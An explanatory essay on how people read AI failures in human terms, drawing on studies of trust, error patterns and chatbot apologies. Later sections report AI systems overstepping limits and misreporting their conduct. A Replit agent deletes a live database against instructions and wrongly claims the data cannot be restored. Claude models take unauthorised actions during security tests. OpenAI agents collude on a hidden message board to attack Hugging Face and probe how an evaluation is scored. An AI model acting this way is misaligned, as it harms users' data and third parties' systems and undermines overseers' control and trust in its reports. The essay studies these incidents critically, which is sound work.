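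More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 among people who had seen easy failures and $0.25 among those who had seen hard ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.161).

This conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's results less than it seems to, partly because their effect was also small. In their experiment, an easy failure lowered confidence in ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one did. Someone who bids according to expected winnings would offer 2.5 cents less for a $0.50 reward if their confidence fell by that much. Anthis and colleagues estimated the penalty at about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so their data are consistent with a true penalty of 2 or 3 cents. They had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

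The two experiments also gave people different evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single answer. In the diagram experiment, anyone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, which, in the ability model, is a sign of high ability. With the invented numbers from before, an AI that fails one easy task and passes one hard one should pass 24% of further hard tasks, compared with 29% for an AI that does the reverse. That gap is 5 points, whereas it is 12 points when the user sees only the failure. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model for scoring tests, the gap disappears because the estimate of ability depends only on how many answers are right. People could therefore have projected human difficulty onto the tool and still made almost equal bids.

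Anthis and colleagues explain their result differently. They distinguish *alignment*, how well an AI's abilities match what the user expected, from *clarity*, how easily the user can see what those abilities are. A calculator is very unlike a person, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. The diagram tool's errors were also easy to understand, because participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty and then read a summary of the results. They could notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams and adjust.

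Two further results suggest that easy errors had some effect. Easy errors lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). And among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found the second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it is consistent with projection being strongest in people who know least about AI.

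They propose a follow-up in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect a hidden pattern of errors to reduce reliance more than one unlike human error. Hidden patterns may be more realistic for chatbots, since users don't see a chatbot's answers in order of difficulty.

### Do people and current models find the same tasks hard?

Projection misleads people only where AI success doesn't track how hard tasks are for humans. Researchers often describe AI's abilities as jagged, because a model can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans stresses that the weak spots are local and hard to see, so a model that is very good on average can still be difficult to use well. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about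 how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark".

People's intuitions about which tasks AI will fail can be right, at least on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found that the longer a software task took human experts, the less often models completed it. Human time, on a logarithmic scale, explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. A manager who assumes that a four-hour programming job is riskier to hand to a model than a ten-minute one is therefore right to generalise from human difficulty.

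How long a task takes a human is much less useful for predicting a single result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only how long these tasks took would expect GPT-5 to succeed about half the time on each, even though its success or failure on most of them was nearly certain.

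In everyday reasoning, people and models often fail on the same questions. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two events better explained what had happened in between. People were right on 82.5% of the questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but on 47.8% of those it got wrong. Across all 160 questions, the correlation between human accuracy and the models' combined accuracy was 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of this agreement may come from poor questions, since the official answer may be wrong when people do no better than chance and most models also choose the other event.

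Other studies find a weaker relation between what people find difficult and what models get wrong. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language and found an average correlation of 0.52, with 0.47 for GPT-5. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and small models tried to understand deliberately confusing code. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for models trained to reason step by step, but models tuned for coding or for following instructions showed no reliable relation. Human difficulty can therefore predict errors better for one model than for another of similar size.

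Stronger models may make more human-like mistakes while also solving problems that people get wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that stronger models' wrong answers to visual pattern puzzles were harder to tell apart from human ones. People and models both tended to settle on rules that were too simple. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers examined these cases but found no single reason for its success.

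Users who project human difficulty onto models are misled in the reverse case, when a model fails where people succeed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in spelling puzzles where people found them easily. Google DeepMind's *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports tests on famous puzzles rewritten to be trivial, and finds that making a task easier doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with clock reading, which the best model got right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%.

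By November 2026, such failures had become much rarer in the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The prompts came in families of four close variants, and the average for these five fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants. Yet all five got at least one attempt right in every family. For these models, one failure on a simple task is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do that kind of task, and even weaker evidence about other kinds. A user would learn more by trying again with slightly different wording.

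The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A user who has seen a model miscount mugs in a picture has good reason to check its answers about other pictures, but little reason to doubt its summary of a contract.

As easy failures become rarer, people who project may react more strongly to each one. In the invented example, high-ability agents fail 2% of easy tasks, and one such failure lowers the chance that an agent has high ability to 6%. If they failed only 0.2%, the same failure would lower it to less than 1%. Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts partly for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail. Surprising failures also make better stories, so users may hear about them more often than they experience them.

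How hard people find a task can still help predict whether an AI will get it right. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments, and human experts' ratings of difficulty predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. But some measures of human difficulty don't help. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined studies of AI systems that mark pupils' short answers, found that disagreement between human markers did not predict where the AI would mark badly. It warns against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty". Human markers disagree when a marking scheme is vague, whereas a model can make mistakes simply because of children's spelling.

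A model's internal activity may be the best guide to its errors. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple statistical tests on this activity can predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will solve a maths or programming problem. The difficulty these tests detect differs systematically from human judgments of difficulty. Users can't see this activity, but a company could use it to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, including answers to questions that look easy.

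## What happens when an AI failure is explained or apologised for in human terms?

After an AI system makes a mistake, users often get an explanation or apology along with the correction. A chatbot may write that it overlooked something, an agent may write that it panicked, and a company may tell reporters what went wrong. Experiments show that such messages can restore trust, but seldom show that the restored trust is warranted, since an apology alone doesn't make the next answer more accurate.

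### Knowing why an aid might err

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three well-known studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, and Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, point out that it did so even when this was unwarranted.

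The same explanation can help or harm, depending on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a student working alone gets 80 of 100 slides right, while one aid gets 90 right and another gets 60. After hearing why the aid might err, the student adopts its answer on a random half of the slides. The student's score rises to 85 with the better aid and falls to 70 with the worse one. The explanation sounds equally convincing in both cases because it gives a reason for the errors but not their number.

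The explanation could help even with the worse aid if it showed the student when to ignore the aid. Suppose the aid mistakes shadows for people, so that it is right about 54 of the 60 slides without heavy shadows but only 6 of the 40 with them. A student who follows the aid on the 60 slides and judges the other 40 without it, again getting 80% of those right, gets 54 + 32 = 86 of the 100 slides right.

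An explanation in human terms usually doesn't tell users what to look out for, because "It got confused" could account for any error. It can still make people feel that they understand the error, and they may think better of the system for it. Weisz and colleagues cite a study by Ehrlich and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept a poor recommendation if it came with a good reason.

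### Human-like agents whose advice gets worse

Making the adviser more human-like can also slow the loss of trust. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents held up better, especially when people were more uncertain. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

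De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. It is useful when a good system makes an isolated mistake and people would otherwise abandon it. In these experiments, however, the advice was deteriorating, so people who held on to their initial trust were responding too slowly to the evidence.

The effect may not be very general. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports an attempt to reproduce it with 60 people, who guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The reliability of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but it showed little resilience for any of them. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, also found that simple human-like cues didn't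 improve trust in an automated agent. The cues didn't make the agent seem human either, so the experiment is better evidence that the cues were weak than of how a convincingly human agent would affect trust.

The best way for an AI agent to apologise can depend on whether it seems human. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Kim and Song had 193 people make 40 choices over five rounds of an investment game, with advice from either a human-like or a machine-like AI agent. After the agent damaged their trust, it apologised and blamed either itself or something external. The human-like agent regained trust better when it blamed itself, and the machine-like agent when it blamed something external.

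Neither apology improves the agent's next recommendation. An investor needs to know whether the stated cause is true and whether it will persist. A fault in the agent's method will continue until someone fixes it, while an unforeseeable market event may leave a sound method intact. Taken at face value, the external explanation therefore gives more reason to keep following the advice. People with the machine-like agent responded as if they had reasoned this way, but people with the human-like agent did the opposite, perhaps because someone who admits a fault seems honest and likely to do better.

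### When a chatbot says sorry

Language models can easily produce fluent apologies, and they can correct their own errors in the same friendly tone in which they made them. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot. Drew chatted about favourite dishes, then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot named Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

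| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) | Fall in belief in the false claim (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well on the false belief, but Drew was rated most credible when it made the correction itself. Sen and Lee conclude that correcting itself protected the chatbot's credibility. They measured credibility only at the end, so they can compare the groups but can't tell how much trust each group had lost.

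Drew hadn't earned the higher ratings, because the same chatbot made the same kinds of false claim in every group and the researchers had planned the corrections in advance. One participant took the correction as a sign that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". This false inference came from comparing Drew with a person, who would usually remember the correction next time. A participant who received the correction from Dr. Kerry concluded that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". Both participants explained a planned error by character traits that Drew didn't have.

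A chatbot that reliably caught its own mistakes would deserve some extra trust. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which showing that the system had actually improved raised trust above its starting level, whereas no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored it after repeated failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports the same pattern in its review of robot research: verbal repairs become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair that fails. This response is sensible, because several failures are better evidence of reliability than any number of apologies. But a robot's failures are often obvious, while a user who doesn't notice that a chatbot has given a second and third wrong date will go on accepting its apology for the first.

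In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot in a mistake, and asked them to choose between two apologies, drawn from three kinds. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm to Alice, and an explanatory one gave a cause for the mistake. People preferred explanatory apologies overall, but they preferred empathic ones when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman. They had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

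The explanatory apology for the invented reference said that the chatbot makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. A user could learn more from this than from the other two apologies, since it implies that the next reference may also be false. Some participants seem to have reacted that way, as about 7% of the reasons people gave for rejecting explanatory apologies in general were that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. That loss of credibility may be useful to someone who has just received a false reference, though a customer service department would count it as a failure.

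The study measured which apology participants liked, but did not ask them to decide whether to accept another answer from the chatbot. Every apology came with a successful repair, and Alice always thanked the chatbot. In ordinary use, a chatbot may apologise for one invented reference and then supply another. Participants could not learn from the study that the apology is the same whether or not the repair succeeds. After the study's invented reference, 14% of comments expressed a belief that AI can learn or improve.

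A human apology can be evidence of future behaviour because it normally includes a commitment to reform. Ashktorab and colleagues take this from the philosopher Nick Smith, whose list of twelve features of a full apology also includes accepting responsibility and feeling appropriate emotions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots lack the capacities that apologising requires of speakers and moral agents, and calls their apologies bullshit. Users can decide how much weight to give an apology without settling that question, as long as they know whether the system behaves differently afterwards.

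Researchers can test whether an AI's apology predicts its later behaviour. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents decide whether to apologise and, in one experiment, whether to add compensation. The researchers compare these decisions with the agents' later moves. A chatbot user can run a rough version of this test by asking the original question again in a new conversation after an apology.

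### The agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that this was a catastrophic failure and that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and it worked.

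Saying that the agent "panicked" gives the deletion a cause and suggests what will happen next, because people who panic lose their judgement briefly, regret it and usually behave well once they are calm. A customer who accepted this account might try to keep the agent calm, or hope it had learned from the experience. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes that included separating customers' test databases from their live ones, which protects the data whatever state the agent is in.

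The word "panicked" could still be useful if it predicts that the agent makes rash changes when it meets unexpected results. Engineers could test this on a copy of the database by repeatedly returning empty results and counting the deletions. Lemkin's screenshots can't show whether this is true, because the agent wrote its account afterwards, in reply to a customer who wanted to know why it had destroyed his data, and many people would write "I panicked" in that position. The word and the bad decision may have had a common cause, as with the panicked text in Gemini's *Pokémon* games.

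### An apology that the company never made

*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how several leading news organisations mistook a chatbot's output for a company's statement in January 2026. People were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls without consent. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Reporters also found a post by Grok on the social network X that expressed deep regret, described a "failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter.

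A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and Reuters included the resulting post in its story as a statement. Reuters later amended the story, but other outlets had already adapted it. *Newsweek* reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC that it was fixing lapses in its safeguards. Ball argues that the journalists saw what they expected, in the usual phrasing and from an account that looked official. Psychologists found the same reliance on surface similarity in people's memory for stories. A text that looks like a press statement reminds people of press statements, and they assume that someone at the company has looked into the problem and approved the wording.

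The post was worthless as evidence of what xAI was doing because its content depended so much on the user's request. A user who had asked for a defiant reply might well have got one. Reporters therefore need to know what the user asked for before they quote a chatbot about its own failure, and they need someone at the company to confirm any promise in the reply.

### Is a model's account of its own failure accurate?

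Lawyers have also quoted chatbots' confessions. In a complaint against Google, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage reported that Gemini had "confirmed" that its training data included N.K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. People generally know whether they have read a book, but Ball explains that a model has no access to its training data after training, so it can't look up the answer. The lawyers have stronger evidence in their claim that Gemini reproduced long passages word for word, which is hard to explain unless the text was in the training data.

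The cases show that a single account can mix statements of very different quality:

| Statement by the AI system | What would confirm or refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent had deleted the database | The database itself and the log of commands | True |
| Lemkin couldn't restore the data | An attempt to restore it | False |
| The agent had panicked | Repeated tests, or measurements of its internal activity | Unknown |
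| xAI was reviewing the failure | A statement from someone at xAI | xAI had issued no such statement |
| A novel was in Gemini's training data | Google's records, or long passages reproduced exactly | The lawyers report such passages |

Models can also be wrong about computations they have just carried out. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method people learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

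Such reports can still be useful. If an agent admits to deleting a file, its user knows where to look and can check. It is riskier to assume that nothing went wrong because an agent reports no problems. The models that AISI questioned about their rule-breaking didn't reliably admit to it, so users still have good reason to check the log.

### Reckless models and their motives

Investigators with access to logs also describe AI failures in human terms, and they have better grounds for doing so than a customer who has only an apology. Anthropic changed its description of one set of failures within two months. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but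 a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) By September, it had found a fourth incident and revised its view. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic still reported the misconfiguration, but judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

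The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the misconfiguration is the whole explanation, a correctly configured test should be safe, but if the models are reckless, similar things should happen even then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Someone who had read only about a misconfiguration would not have expected this. It is one incident, and the model was again running without its usual cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

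"Reckless" also suggests more than the finding supports. A reckless driver knows that other people are in danger and doesn't care enough to slow down. Anthropic found that the models had evidence and gave it too little weight, which doesn't require any attitude towards the people at risk. The word also doesn't specify how much evidence would have been enough. Researchers could repeat a task with increasingly clear signs that the target is real, and record how clear the signs must be before a model stops. That would give engineers a number to improve and show testers how plainly to mark the limits of a test.

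The word "reckless" also leaves out the human decisions. People chose to run the models without the safeguards of the released versions, told them they had no internet access, and failed to make sure this was true. If a report used only that word, the next test team would have no reason to check its network settings.

Describing an AI's "motive" raises similar questions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Two METR employees and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an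 unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

A purely technical report would list the security holes the agents had used so that engineers could close them, but it would not help anyone predict what the agents would try next. If the motive was mainly to get the answers, storing them somewhere else should remove most of the incentive. If it was to learn how the scoring worked, the agents may keep looking for the grading code even when no answers are within reach. "Motive" is therefore a useful term, provided that investigators test such predictions.

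People can't infer much about each agent from a motive they attribute to the group. About 500 of the agents on the message board, for example, didn't join the attack. The word "motive" also makes it easy to stop asking questions too early, because in everyday life a motive often completes an explanation. With an AI system, investigators still have to explain why training produced that motive. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover both which "motives" drove the behaviour and how they arose from training and deployment.

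### Who gets the blame

Critics of human terms worry about responsibility as well as trust. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" hides the difference between a program's output and someone's decision to act on it. People choose the training data, objectives and thresholds, and decide where to use the system. Brookings recommends that laws reserve "decide" for people and institutions. A rule that says "AI verifies identity" could instead name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold it must meet.

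The Grok case shows how the shift can happen. xAI had offered reporters nothing except an insult, yet readers learned that Grok was sorry and that repairs were under way. The writer Parker Molloy, whom Ball quotes, called such language a gift to companies that don't want to answer for their products' failures. Some experimental evidence also supports this. The wording of the "Dr. AI" story affected how much responsibility readers assigned to the AI and its makers. People who rode in the self-driving car called Iris blamed the car and its makers less for an accident than people who rode in the same car without a name or a voice.

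Other evidence suggests that people are reluctant to blame a machine. Hou and colleagues found that human wording in articles had no clear effect on how people assigned responsibility. In the apology study by Ashktorab and colleagues, participants rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at only 2.53 out of 7. In their explanations, 39% of responses described chatbots as programmed code that can't act for itself, and 31% pointed to the people who make, control or use them. These participants had read a series of first-person apologies, but the study had no comparison group that read none, so it can't show whether the apologies shifted any blame.

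Technical language can also deflect blame. In the scenario about careers for Alice, the explanatory apology attributed the chatbot's bias to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. In a more serious example, Anthropic's July report attributed the failure mainly to a misconfigured environment that belonged to a third party. Its September report described the models as reckless, and this more human description made the company more responsible because it had trained them. Similarly, the Replit agent's dramatic confession didn't stop customers from demanding an answer from the chief executive, who gave one.

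People can also blame an AI more without blaming its company less. A reader may think worse of both an agent that "lied" and the company that released it. Hou and colleagues couldn't detect this because they measured responsibility with a ranking, in which one party can rise only if another falls. Experiments on failure words would need to ask about each party separately to find out whether calling a chatbot a liar makes people blame its maker less.
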